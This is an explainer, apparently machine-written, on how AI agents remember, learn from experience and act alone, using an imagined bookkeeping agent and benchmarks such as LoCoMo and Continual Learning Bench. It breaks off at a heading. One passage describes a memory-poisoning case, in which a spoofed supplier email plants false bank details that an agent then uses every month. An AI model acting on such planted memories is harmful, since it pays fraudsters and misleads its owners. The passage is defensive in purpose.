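# Memory, Continual Learning and Agency in AI Systems: Engineering Problems or Research Problems?

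## What is the disagreement about?

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer trains a model on a very large body of text, and after its release the model normally doesn't change until a new version replaces it. Companies now want these models not only to answer single questions but also to remember earlier work, improve at a job with practice, and complete long tasks without supervision. Some researchers think better software around the model will provide these abilities, while others think someone first has to discover a new way for machines to learn.

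### From a model to an agent

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units. Each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences the other. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network produces useful output. One mid-sized model that anyone can download has 27 billion weights, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a news report on a university experiment. What a model has learned about French grammar or double-entry bookkeeping is stored in its weights, which no longer change after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in Transformer, an online publication about AI, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

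Everything else reaches the model through its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, could take in about 2 million tokens, which Transformer equates to about 25 novels. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so each time the user sends a message, the software sends the whole conversation again and the model rereads it from the beginning. A new conversation starts without any of the earlier text.

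A model can still learn from examples in its context window. If it sees three invoices with the right account codes, it will usually code the fourth in the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI first demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020. The model's weights do not change, so the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the window.

An agent is a model in a loop. A program sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of tools, such as a search function or access to a bank feed. The model responds with a request, for instance to fetch the March bank statement. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a time or cost limit. This program is called the scaffold, or harness. The harness in Karten's *Continual Harness* also lets a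 model store memories, write reusable skills, delegate tasks to subagents and revise its own prompt.

### Three abilities in one bookkeeper

Suppose a small company hires an AI agent to keep its accounts. *How GenAI can save you time during the accounting cycle*, guidance from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes a cycle that starts when somebody notices a sale, purchase or expense in an email or PDF. The bookkeeper then records it as a journal entry with its debits and credits. At the end of the month, the bookkeeper closes the books by reconciling the ledger with the bank statement, correcting errors and issuing the reports.

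If a business owner mentions in January that she wants the lease on the delivery van filed under "transport" and not "equipment", an agent with memory files the March payment correctly without being told again. By default, agents don't retain such information between sessions. Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), which announces a workshop for developers, states: "Every time you close a session, your agent loses everything it learned." Developers usually address this by having the agent write notes to a file or database, which the scaffold can put back into the context window later. Transformer compares the result to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Choosing what to write down is difficult because the agent has to judge what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, according to Anthropic's *The components of agent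 memory* (2026).

Continual learning is something else. Over a year a human bookkeeper gets faster, finds out which supplier tends to bill twice, asks fewer questions, and copes better with a kind of transaction that she has not met before. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the state of the field, defines the ability as that of a system "to keep improving throughout its existence". It is easy to mistake for plain competence, and Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, warns that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them. He proposes comparing the agent with an identical copy whose memory somebody wipes between tasks. The difference between the two scores is the gain:

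gain = score with accumulated experience − score without it

An agent that scores 95% with or without its history has a gain of zero. An agent that scores 60% without its history and 80% with it has a gain of 20 points, so it is the better learner even though it is worse at bookkeeping.

Agency here means the ability to pursue a goal through many actions with little human help. It does not imply consciousness or will. For the bookkeeper, it means closing the month alone. DualEntry, an accounting software vendor, tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows, including the month-end close. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* gives the best accuracy as 77.3%. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026) reports later results, in which no model exceeded 85%. These figures call for some caution, because the company benefits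 from the finding that models need accounting controls around them. They still illustrate why a long job is harder than a short one. If a close took ten steps, each with an independent 85% chance of being right, the whole close would be right about one time in five. This is not a forecast, since real errors are not independent and software can catch an entry that does not balance. AccountingBench is a closer match to the imaginary bookkeeper's job. For this test, the research team Penrose Labs had popular models of the time close the books of a real business. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that the models failed.

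A system can have any one of these abilities without the other two. A chatbot with a notes file can bring up the van lease in every conversation, but it has no agency because it cannot open the ledger, and it doesn't learn, so its judgement is the same in December as it was in January. An agent with no memory or learning might close the books for twelve months in a row without help, but it would start each month from the same instructions and have to identify the double-billing supplier from scratch.

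Learning on its own is harder to picture. One example is a program that only sorts transactions into accounts, which its developer retrains every week on the accountant's corrections. Its error rate falls, but nobody can use it to look up what the accountant said in May, and it takes no action beyond attaching a label. Learning does require something to last, in this case the altered weights, but that need not be a record of any event.

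Memory and learning are still hard to separate in practice, because a good note can improve performance. An agent that writes down "check this supplier's invoice numbers for duplicates" will do better next month. Lorica distinguishes the two by performance on new problems, since a stored procedure can make recurring work more efficient without making the agent any better at work it has not seen.

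Part of the dispute is about the word "learning". For Transformer, learning is at its core what happens when a model updates its weights. That definition settles the question without an experiment, because an agent with fixed weights can never learn, whatever its notes contain. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this view to three assumptions in older research: that learning happens in a training stage before release, that the weights carry the result, and that the updates come from gradient-based optimisation, the standard procedure for adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces error. They treat all three as choices. In their scheme, an agent can also build up capability in the harness, which includes its memory, its library of skills and the rules by which it works. The wiped-copy comparison can be used under either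 view, since it measures what the agent does, regardless of where the improvement is stored.

### When is a problem "engineering"?

"Engineering" and "breakthrough" are vague words, so two people can agree about every experiment and still disagree about which word applies. It helps to ask what would happen if a competent, well-funded team set out today to reach a stated target.

- The problem is engineering if known components reach the target with more effort, more money or better integration.
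- It is a breakthrough problem if no known method reaches the target at any realistic budget.
- Ordinary incremental research fills the wide space in between. Methods exist that work partly, or on a small scale, and there is good reason to expect that variations on them will do better, but nobody could yet write the specification.

One working system at an affordable price would prove that known components are enough, but no number of failures would prove that a breakthrough is needed, because the next combination of known components might work. Failures can still make the breakthrough claim more likely if teams keep spending more on the same components and the gain stays flat. If the gain rises with spending, the claim becomes less likely.

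Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort the open problems in a similar way, but they group engineering and incremental research together as "business-as-usual". The next level is "standard breakthroughs", on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and the highest is "paradigm shifts", on the scale of the pretrained Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They measure AI systems using a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that scores ten abilities against those of a well-educated adult. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57% overall and zero on long-term memory storage. They think long-term memory storage needs a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift, and they expect business-as-usual work to close nearly every other gap.

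Khoja and Hiscott use long-term memory storage and continual learning as two names for one ability. For the bookkeeper, remembering the van lease and becoming more skilled over a year therefore share a single score, although a notes file goes a long way towards remembering the lease. None of their ten abilities is working alone through a long job, so a verdict on their list doesn't yet cover agency.

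Much of the disagreement is about what counts as incremental research. For example, one can describe the reasoning models of 2024 as either steady progress or a breakthrough. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train models to work through a problem in writing before answering. Both the training method and the written reasoning were already familiar, but combining them changed what models could do. Two people who classify this episode differently may expect the same thing to happen with continual learning and still say they disagree.

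Newer work is ambiguous in the same way. In October 2026 Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni published Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a method that gives a model regular offline periods to move what it has learned during use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* traces the idea through two earlier designs from the same line of research, over about two years. The reported results include mathematics tests on a model with 8 billion weights. An optimist can see modest steps that are getting closer to the goal. A sceptic can reply that a method does not yet count as a known way to build a large deployed system if it has not been demonstrated in one.

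Researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities wrote in a November 2026 preprint that "the wall between training and inference is a limit of our tools", which is the optimist's case in one line. Inference is the use of a finished model. The researchers had a 27-billion-weight model edit its own weights without ordinary training, and the best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, as The Rio Times reports, so the gains did not accumulate. The point of continual learning is to build on earlier gains, and the experiment does not show whether the model can do this.

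### Good enough for what?

Whether the problem is one of engineering or research also depends on what the company wants to build. Suppose it wants a useful product that reads incoming documents, proposes entries, applies the owner's stated preferences and leaves the checking to a person. ICAEW already describes generative AI suggesting classifications, which a person then quickly sense-checks. Known components are enough to build this, and the remaining problems are mostly the error rate and the price.

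Most of the serious disagreement is about a more demanding target, replacing a human employee. One reason it is more demanding is that an employee's records can outgrow the context window. If the firm has 1,000 transactions a month and each brings 500 tokens of invoices and emails, the records grow by half a million tokens a month and fill a window of 2 million in four months. After that, the system has to select, summarise or absorb past records. Khoja and Hiscott consider long windows an impractical substitute for long-term memory over weeks or months. Whether selection and summaries can work as well over a year as the window does over an afternoon is an empirical question.

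Learning without limit is harder still. The agent would add payroll, then tax law, then another industry's accounts, for decades, with each subject making the next one easier. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that no model can fit arbitrarily many documents or notes into its context or be trained on arbitrarily many synthetic documents. The essay leaves two possibilities open. Combining notes, retrieval and regular transfer into the weights may be enough, with expense and technical difficulty as the main obstacles. Alternatively, developers may have to remove the hard boundary between what a model learns in context and what its weights hold. Both camps tend to skip the essay's caveat that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal, since a model that learns a new field less efficiently than a mathematician may still find new results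 in it.

People who take the engineering position hold that notes, retrieval, tools, longer contexts and periodic retraining, which all exist now, will together give agents the memory, skill and independence of a capable employee. They think the remaining work is to make these parts cheaper and more reliable and to combine them.

People who hold the breakthrough position think an agent whose model stops changing at release cannot gain competence from experience as a person does, however good its notes and tools become. In their view, researchers still have to find a way for a model to keep learning from its own work without catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of abilities it had before. Some also consider planning and reliability unsolved fundamental problems, as *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* does.

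## How do deployed agents carry information from one session to the next?

Memory is the only one of the three abilities that companies already sell. With its weights fixed, an agent can carry information into a new session only through the context window. The main designs differ in what they save and how they select what to put back into the context.

### Keeping the whole history

The simplest design saves every message and document and sends all of them with each call. This avoids losing details in a summary or missing them in a search. If the business owner explained the van lease in January, the model still receives her exact words in March.

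The drawback is cost. A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each new token it looks back over the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Every layer of the network holds two lists of numbers for every earlier token. One list, the key, lets the model work out how relevant that token is to the new one. The other, the value, holds the information that the model takes from it. The server keeps these lists in fast memory, because computing them again for each new token would waste a great deal of work. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and its size follows from a short formula:

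bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A head is one of several attention mechanisms that run side by side in a layer, and the head size is the number of entries in each of its keys and values. A large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 16-bit (2-byte) numbers needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 328 GB for a conversation of a million tokens. The imaginary bookkeeper's records, which grow by half a million tokens a month, would add about 164 GB every month.

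Newer attention designs need a much smaller cache. If the model in the example had 64 attention heads and each kept its own keys and values, a million tokens would take 2.6 TB. The example's figure of 328 GB already assumes that every eight heads share one set. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, compresses each layer's keys and values into one short list, which has 576 numbers per token in its V3 model. With 80 layers, a million tokens would then take about 92 GB. Other designs limit most layers to recent tokens. If 60 of the example's 80 layers kept only the last 4,096 tokens, its cache would shrink from 328 GB to about 83 GB.

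In all of these designs, the cache still grows with the history. Some networks avoid this by compressing everything they have read into a fixed-size state, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a framework paper on agent memory, points out that such a state can hold only limited information.

Long histories are also slow to process. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, note that the computing time for attention grows with the square of the context length, so a history ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much of it. A provider can avoid rereading the history by saving the cache between calls, but then it has to store those hundreds of gigabytes.

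A long context can also make the model less accurate. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, performance can fall sharply depending on the length of the text, the position of the relevant passage and the difficulty of the task, even when everything fits in the window. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian, spends hours on programming questions and then asks about dinner, when the one relevant sentence sits among thousands of tokens of code. Both papers rely on other people's measurements, as Packer and colleagues did in 2023, and models have improved a good deal since the earliest of those measurements. The evidence that accuracy can fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for how far it falls in a current model.

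### Summaries and notes

An agent that works for hours may fill its context window within one session. A common response is compaction, in which the scaffold prompts the model to summarise the history so far and then replaces the history with the summary. If the scaffold saves the last summary, the next session can start from it.

Any summary leaves out details, and repeated compaction compounds the losses because each new summary draws on the previous one. If every round kept 90% of the details, about 35% would be left after ten rounds. Real losses are less regular, and a good summary drops the trivial details first. But a detail that looks trivial when the summary is written, such as an unusual invoice number, may be needed months later to catch a duplicate invoice.

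Alternatively, the agent can keep a notes file, which the scaffold loads when the next session starts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a plain text file called CLAUDE.md this way. People can read such a file, correct it and copy it to another agent, which they cannot do with a key-value cache. But the file has to stay short, because it uses tokens every time the scaffold loads it, and it contains only what someone thought to write down.

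### Searching a store

When the records are too long to load, the scaffold can search them and load only what seems relevant. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and it works as follows:

1. The software cuts the saved text into chunks, for instance one per email.
2. An embedding model, a smaller neural network, converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A vector database stores each vector with its text.
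3. When a request arrives, the embedding model converts it into a vector too.
4. The database ranks the chunks by how similar their vectors are to that of the request. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
5. The scaffold inserts the top few chunks into the context window, next to the request.

The number of tokens depends on how many chunks the scaffold inserts, so the model doesn't have to read more tokens for five years of email than for five weeks. But searching by similarity to the request can return chunks that aren't useful and miss ones that are. Suppose the owner once wrote "treat anything from Harris the way we treat the van". When a forklift invoice from Harris arrives, a search for "Harris" will probably find that sentence. But the agent also needs the January message about the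 van, which mentions neither Harris nor forklifts, so it has to search again.

A relational database suits records with fixed fields. It stores them in tables, with columns for supplier, date and so on, and a query such as "all payments to Harris in March" returns every match. Vector search instead returns the few closest chunks, whether or not they answer the query. But a database's columns have to be chosen in advance, and an offhand remark may not fit any of them.

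### Paging, as in MemGPT

MemGPT combines these parts and lets the model manage them. Packer and colleagues took the idea from operating systems, which let a program use more memory than a computer has by moving data between fast memory and disk. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory. It holds fixed instructions, a small block of key facts that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. Outside the window, MemGPT keeps a database of all past messages, known as recall storage, and an archive for documents and other long texts.

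The queue fills up as the conversation goes on. When the window is about 70% full, the software inserts a warning, and the model can respond by saving important facts to the editable block or the archive. When the window is full, the software removes a batch of messages, perhaps half a window's worth. It then generates a new summary from the old one and the removed messages, and places it at the front of the queue. This is compaction, except that the removed messages also stay in recall storage indefinitely.

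To get them back, the model requests a search. The software returns the results a page at a time so that they do not fill the window. The model can also request another turn immediately, so it can run several searches before it answers. In the forklift case, it could look up Harris, find the reference to the van and then look up the van.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a paper that compares AI systems with computer hardware, calls MemGPT the foundational work in this line and notes that it grew into a platform called Letta. The design needs no change to the model, but the model must recognise when to save and when to search.

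### Automatic extraction, as in Mem0

Mem0 uses a separate process, instead of the agent, to make that decision. The process reads the conversation and maintains a list of short facts. Chhikara and colleagues, who work at the company that makes Mem0, describe two phases.

In the extraction phase, a language model receives the latest exchange, a running summary of the conversation and the messages just before the exchange (ten in the reported experiments). It returns the facts that seem worth keeping. From the January conversation, it might extract "The owner files the van lease under transport."

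In the update phase, the system fetches the ten stored facts most similar to each new one. The language model then chooses whether to add the new fact, update an existing one with more detail, delete one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. If the owner says in April that the lease now belongs under "vehicle costs", the system should remove or amend the January entry so that a later search does not return two conflicting rules.

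Deletion causes its own problem for a bookkeeper, because "transport" was the right category until April and an auditor may ask about February. A second version of Mem0 stores facts as a graph of people, places and things connected by labelled relationships. It marks outdated relationships as invalid instead of erasing them, so the system can still answer questions about the past.

### Memory in ChatGPT and Dots

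ChatGPT's memory has similarly moved from notes to automatic extraction. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, ChatGPT's first memory system, from April 2024, kept a list of saved memories. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI concedes that the result could resemble a person who writes down a few points and forgets the rest.

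In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws memories from past chats without being asked. At first dreaming only supplemented the list of saved memories, but the 2026 version can replace it. It also revises memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. OpenAI reports that in its own tests the new system is better than earlier versions at recalling facts, following preferences and staying current. It also says that it cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which matters because the process has to run over the chats of hundreds of millions of people.

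Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, and sometimes see which past chat or file contributed to an answer. But OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details and that the listed sources may not include every factor behind a response. Deleting a fact is complicated because it can be stored in several places. Choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source intact, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete it from the saved memories, the summary, the chats, the files and any connected apps. ChatGPT searches for earlier context only when that is likely to help, so it has to determine whether to search as well as what to search for.

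OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September 2026, and *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". The Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says that each Dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer and is available through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams. It also says that a Dot keeps learning from feedback and picks up its user's preferences, way of thinking and standards. That description could fit a memory file, a ChatGPT-style summary or altered weights, so it doesn't show how a Dot stores what it learns.

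Voorhees (2026), an early user, reports in *OpenAI's Dots* that each person gets a single Dot with one continuous conversation. After a day's work, he had to scroll back through the thread to find earlier results because the app's search did not cover it. He started moving larger projects into separate threads of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had the Dot manage them. Both Voorhees and Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, report that OpenAI plans to let people have several Dots. The search problem is an engineering problem, since searching a stored conversation is a solved task.

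### How well do these systems recall?

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT on conversations between pairs of people, spread over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. A language model wrote questions that a participant could answer only by remembering an earlier session. GPT-4 answered 92.5% of them correctly with MemGPT, and 32.1% with only a summary of the five sessions. MemGPT raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 35.3% to 93.4%.

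The comparison is better evidence of how much a summary loses than of any advantage of paging over keeping the whole history, which the experiment didn't test. Five sessions of a dozen messages make about 60 messages, or roughly 3,000 tokens at the paper's own estimate of 50 tokens per message. GPT-4 Turbo could read 128,000 tokens, so the whole history would have fitted into its window many times over. The model also matters, since GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 66.9% with the same storage and search functions.

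LoCoMo, a widely used test of conversational memory, contains ten conversations, each split over several sessions and averaging 26,000 tokens. Each conversation comes with about 200 questions, some of which need a single fact, while others combine facts from different sessions or concern the order or date of events. Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 and several alternatives on it, all with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A second language model marked the answers, because the older method of counting shared words would give "born in July" nearly full marks when the right answer is "born in March".

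| Method | Tokens supplied per question | Correct answers | 95% of responses arrived within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 26,031 | 72.9% | 17.1 s |
| Mem0 with graph | 3,616 | 68.4% | 2.6 s |
| Mem0 | 1,764 | 66.9% | 1.4 s |
| Zep, a rival memory service | 3,911 | 66.0% | 2.9 s |
| Best RAG setting (two chunks of 256 tokens) | about 512 | 61.0% | 1.9 s |
| ChatGPT's saved memories | 4,437 | 52.9% | 0.9 s |

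Giving the model the whole conversation produced the best answers, even in a test run by the maker of Mem0, a memory system. Mem0 scored within six points of that approach while supplying about a fifteenth of the tokens, and it was about twelve times as fast. That trade-off may suit a chat product, but an accountant might prefer to wait for the better answer.

Chhikara and colleagues argue that memory systems become more favourable as conversations get longer, because rereading everything takes more and more computation. They are right that the computation grows, although they call the growth "exponential" and attention work increases only with the square of the length. LoCoMo cannot show how accuracy changes in longer conversations, because its own fit easily into a modern context window. The scores also date from 2025, so stronger models would probably raise all of them, and the ChatGPT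 row describes the old saved list, before dreaming. That list did particularly badly on questions about time, scoring 21.7%, mainly because most of its entries lacked dates even though the researchers had asked for them.

Another test, LongMemEval, covers abilities a bookkeeper would need, which *Model-Native Computing Architecture* lists as extracting information, reasoning about time, updating knowledge and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. The last is easy to overlook because a system that always answers can score well on a test where every question has an answer, and then invent a payment date in real use.

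### Which failures have known remedies?

Keeping the original text is a straightforward remedy for lossy summaries, since text takes up little storage compared with a key-value cache. MemGPT shows that a model can search the full record when the summary lacks detail. Retrieval is still a problem, because the agent has to notice that something is missing before it will search.

Missed retrieval is harder to eliminate. A record can remain in the database but become useless because newer entries rank above it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting". Sometimes the agent doesn't search because nothing in its context suggests that a relevant record exists. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), calls this "memory blindness" and traces it to software that moves too much out of the context window.

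RAG's accuracy on LoCoMo varied widely with its settings. The system answered 50.2% of questions correctly with one 256-token chunk per question and 61.0% with two. A single chunk of 4,096 tokens gave the model far more text, but the score fell to 36.8%, probably because one vector then has to represent many topics and matches none of them well. Developers can tune the chunk size, fetch more results, search repeatedly, or keep a short index of the store permanently in the context window. These are all known techniques, and the tokens and time they require are also known. Reducing missed retrieval is therefore engineering by the definition in the previous section, even though no setting eliminates it.

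People also blame retrieval for errors that have other causes. GPT-4o mini answered 27% of the LoCoMo questions incorrectly even with the entire conversation in its context window, so that it needed no retrieval. Mem0 answered 33% incorrectly. Even a perfect search would therefore probably have left most of Mem0's errors. Fixing those would require a model that better understands the conversation or, in some cases, better questions or fairer grading.

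Existing systems have ways to handle stale facts when the owner announces a change or a date passes. Mem0 compares new facts with old ones, its graph version keeps the outdated ones for reference, and ChatGPT's dreaming rewrites plans as past events. Unannounced changes are harder. If the company sells the van in June, the only sign may be a payment from a dealer, and the system has to infer that the rule about the lease no longer applies. Updating is also risky, because software that merges or overwrites entries can destroy a record that was still valid. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* concludes that current agents do not reliably combine retrieval, updating, long-range use and selective forgetting. Better models will probably infer more of the unannounced changes, so this looks like incremental research, though there is no established method yet.

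False memories are the least understood of the four. An extraction model can misread a conversation, or record a third party's claim as if the owner had confirmed it. For example, an email that appears to come from a supplier might say that its bank details have changed. If the system stores the new account number as a plain fact, the agent may pay a fraudster every month, because it will treat the number as correct in every later session. A sensible precaution is to store the source with every fact and to ask a person before acting on a consequential one. ChatGPT's list of sources partly does this.

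The scores in the table don't measure how often such errors occur. LoCoMo originally included questions with no answer in the conversation, to test whether a system would say so. Chhikara and colleagues left them out because the dataset supplied no reference answers for them, so none of the scores penalize a system for inventing a memory.

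## Do agents get better at a job by doing it?

An agent gets better at bookkeeping only if this month's work makes it faster or more accurate on next month's unfamiliar transactions. While its weights stay fixed, any lesson from this month must be stored as text or code that the scaffold can supply. Researchers have tried several ways of writing such lessons, and since June 2026 a handful of tests have measured whether they help.

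### Turning experience into text

Reflexion, a 2023 method, lets an agent retry a task after a failure. A language model reads the record of the failed attempt and writes a short explanation, such as "I matched the payment by amount alone, and two invoices had the same amount". The scaffold adds this explanation to the prompt for the next attempt. The agent in *CLIN* (2023) updates a written memory after every trial, including notes on actions that contributed nothing. The memory is also meant to help with tasks the agent has not seen.

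Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stores programs instead of advice. When the model writes a working program, such as one that makes a pickaxe, the scaffold saves it in a library with a description, and later programs can call it. A bookkeeping agent could similarly save a script that reads one bank's odd export format. An advantage of code over advice is that the scaffold can run it to check that it still works.

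ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) maintains a playbook, a growing list of strategies and warnings. After each task, one call to a language model draws lessons from the attempt, and another turns them into small additions or corrections to the list. These small edits are meant to preserve details that would be lost by repeatedly rewriting the whole document.

GEPA revises the agent's instructions. It runs a prompt on a batch of examples, then has a language model read the results and feedback and write a revised prompt. It keeps several good prompts, including some that are best on only a few examples, so that later revisions can start from any of them. Because GEPA needs a supply of scored examples, it is better suited to tuning an agent before release than to improving one already in use.

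The form the lessons take matters. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) compared several kinds of stored experience on six coding benchmarks, all with the small model GPT-5 mini, and insights had the highest average score. In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026), a language model invented memory designs, wrote them as code and tested them in four game-like environments. The resulting designs beat the best human-made ones and differed between environments. Developers can probably still improve agents with better memory designs, though perhaps not with a single design for every job.

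### A test with something to discover

A stronger model can do better on most tests without learning anything during them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tried to prevent this by building six series of tasks around facts that no model could know from training but that an agent can work out as it goes. Two or three domain experts reviewed each series to check that it was realistic and that experience ought to help. (CL-bench, which has almost the same name, is a separate test of learning from documents supplied in the prompt.)

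| Job | Tasks in the series | What an agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are |
| Mapping radio transmitters from repeated scans | 90 | A fixed set of channels, some silent for long periods |
| Estimating survival with a fictional disease | 20 | Factors that five differently organised studies share |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | Table names, units and other conventions |
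| Playing poker against one opponent at a time | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy |
| Forecasting furniture sales in three cities | 12 | Growth rates by product and place |

The database series is closest to office work. The agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The columns have deliberately cryptic names, such as "prc" for price. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while the other two product groups use dollars. One group lacks a table that the others have, and some columns are meant to mislead, such as an outdated 30-day average rating with most values missing. A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that has already found the right table and column may need one query where a new agent needs three or four.

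After question 20, the researchers migrate the database to a new format. Electronics gets a second price column with updated prices but keeps the old one. A new column for verified purchases has values in only 70% of its rows. The musical instruments group gets a new table of product attributes, while the old table remains, with some rows missing, under a name ending in "_legacy". These changes are hard to notice because a query on the old price column still runs without error and returns a plausible but outdated number. An agent that trusts its notes may therefore do worse than an agent without notes.

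### How to calculate gain

Asawa and colleagues measure gain much as Lorica does, by running each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start on every task. Suppose a bookkeeping agent closes four months and receives a score between 0 and 1 for each. All of these figures are invented:

| Month | With experience | Fresh start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
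| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

March may be a harder month than April, but that affects both columns equally, so it largely cancels out. The gain over the four months is 0.60, or 0.15 per month.

The six jobs have different units, from big blinds in poker to the accuracy of a forecast. To average them, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement that the system had to begin with:

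normalised gain = (average with experience − average fresh start) / (maximum − average fresh start)

With a maximum of 1, the example gives 0.15 / 0.50, or 30%. A second agent that goes from 0.90 to 0.95 has a smaller plain gain, 0.05, but a larger normalised gain, 0.05 / 0.10, or 50%. The two measures can therefore rank agents in opposite orders. Neither measures how good an agent is at the job, so Asawa and colleagues also report a normalised reward, which uses GPT-5.4's fresh-start score as the starting point for every system. A system can learn a lot and still have a poor reward if it started far behind GPT-5.4.

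### What the memory systems achieved

The systems in the test use five models from the first half of 2026 or shortly before. "Plain context" keeps the whole history as long as it fits, and "Notepad" has the model keep notes. Claude Code and Codex keep a single long conversation and compact it when necessary.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
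| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 8.0% | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.2 |
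| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | −0.2% | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.3 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15.2 |

Every system improved with experience on average, but the best one, which used the simplest method, achieved only about a quarter of the available improvement. ACE had the highest cost and one of the lowest gains.

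Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their figures support this for ACE and mostly for the notepad, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched plain context on gain at almost the same cost. The uncertainty is also large. The 95% interval for plain context with GPT-5.4 is about nine points either way. The length of the test also favors plain context, because the longest series has only 120 tasks, while a real bookkeeper's records would soon outgrow the context window.

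The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, gives somewhat different figures from the paper's for the same 12 systems. In its version of 25 November 2026, plain context and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, share the best gain of 24.1%. Mem0 reaches 22.4%, compared with 18.9% for plain context with the same model, and the GPT-5.4 notepad reaches 15.6%, twice its figure in the paper. These differences weaken the case against memory systems a little more. The leaderboard has no results for Claude Fable, GPT-6 Astra or any other newer model, so the test doesn't show how well current models learn.

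Results also varied widely between jobs, which the averages don't show. In the radio task, GPT-5.4 with plain context reached an average accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.22 when it started fresh. In the disease task, no system found much of the hidden structure. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the best result of all in sales forecasting, where its total score rose from 4.3 to 10.1 out of 12. But in poker, the same combination won 115 big blinds with its notes and 317 without them. The opponents changed four times, and notes about one opponent can be wrong for the next.

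Much of the gain comes from retaining information. In the sales task, a new agent sees one store's data for one year because the simulated company deletes older exports. An experienced agent may have saved data from several years and stores. In the radio task, the agent mainly has to remember transmitters that have gone quiet. Both kinds of memory are useful at work, but keeping old data does not necessarily make someone better at forecasting.

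### Keeping old lessons and learning new ones

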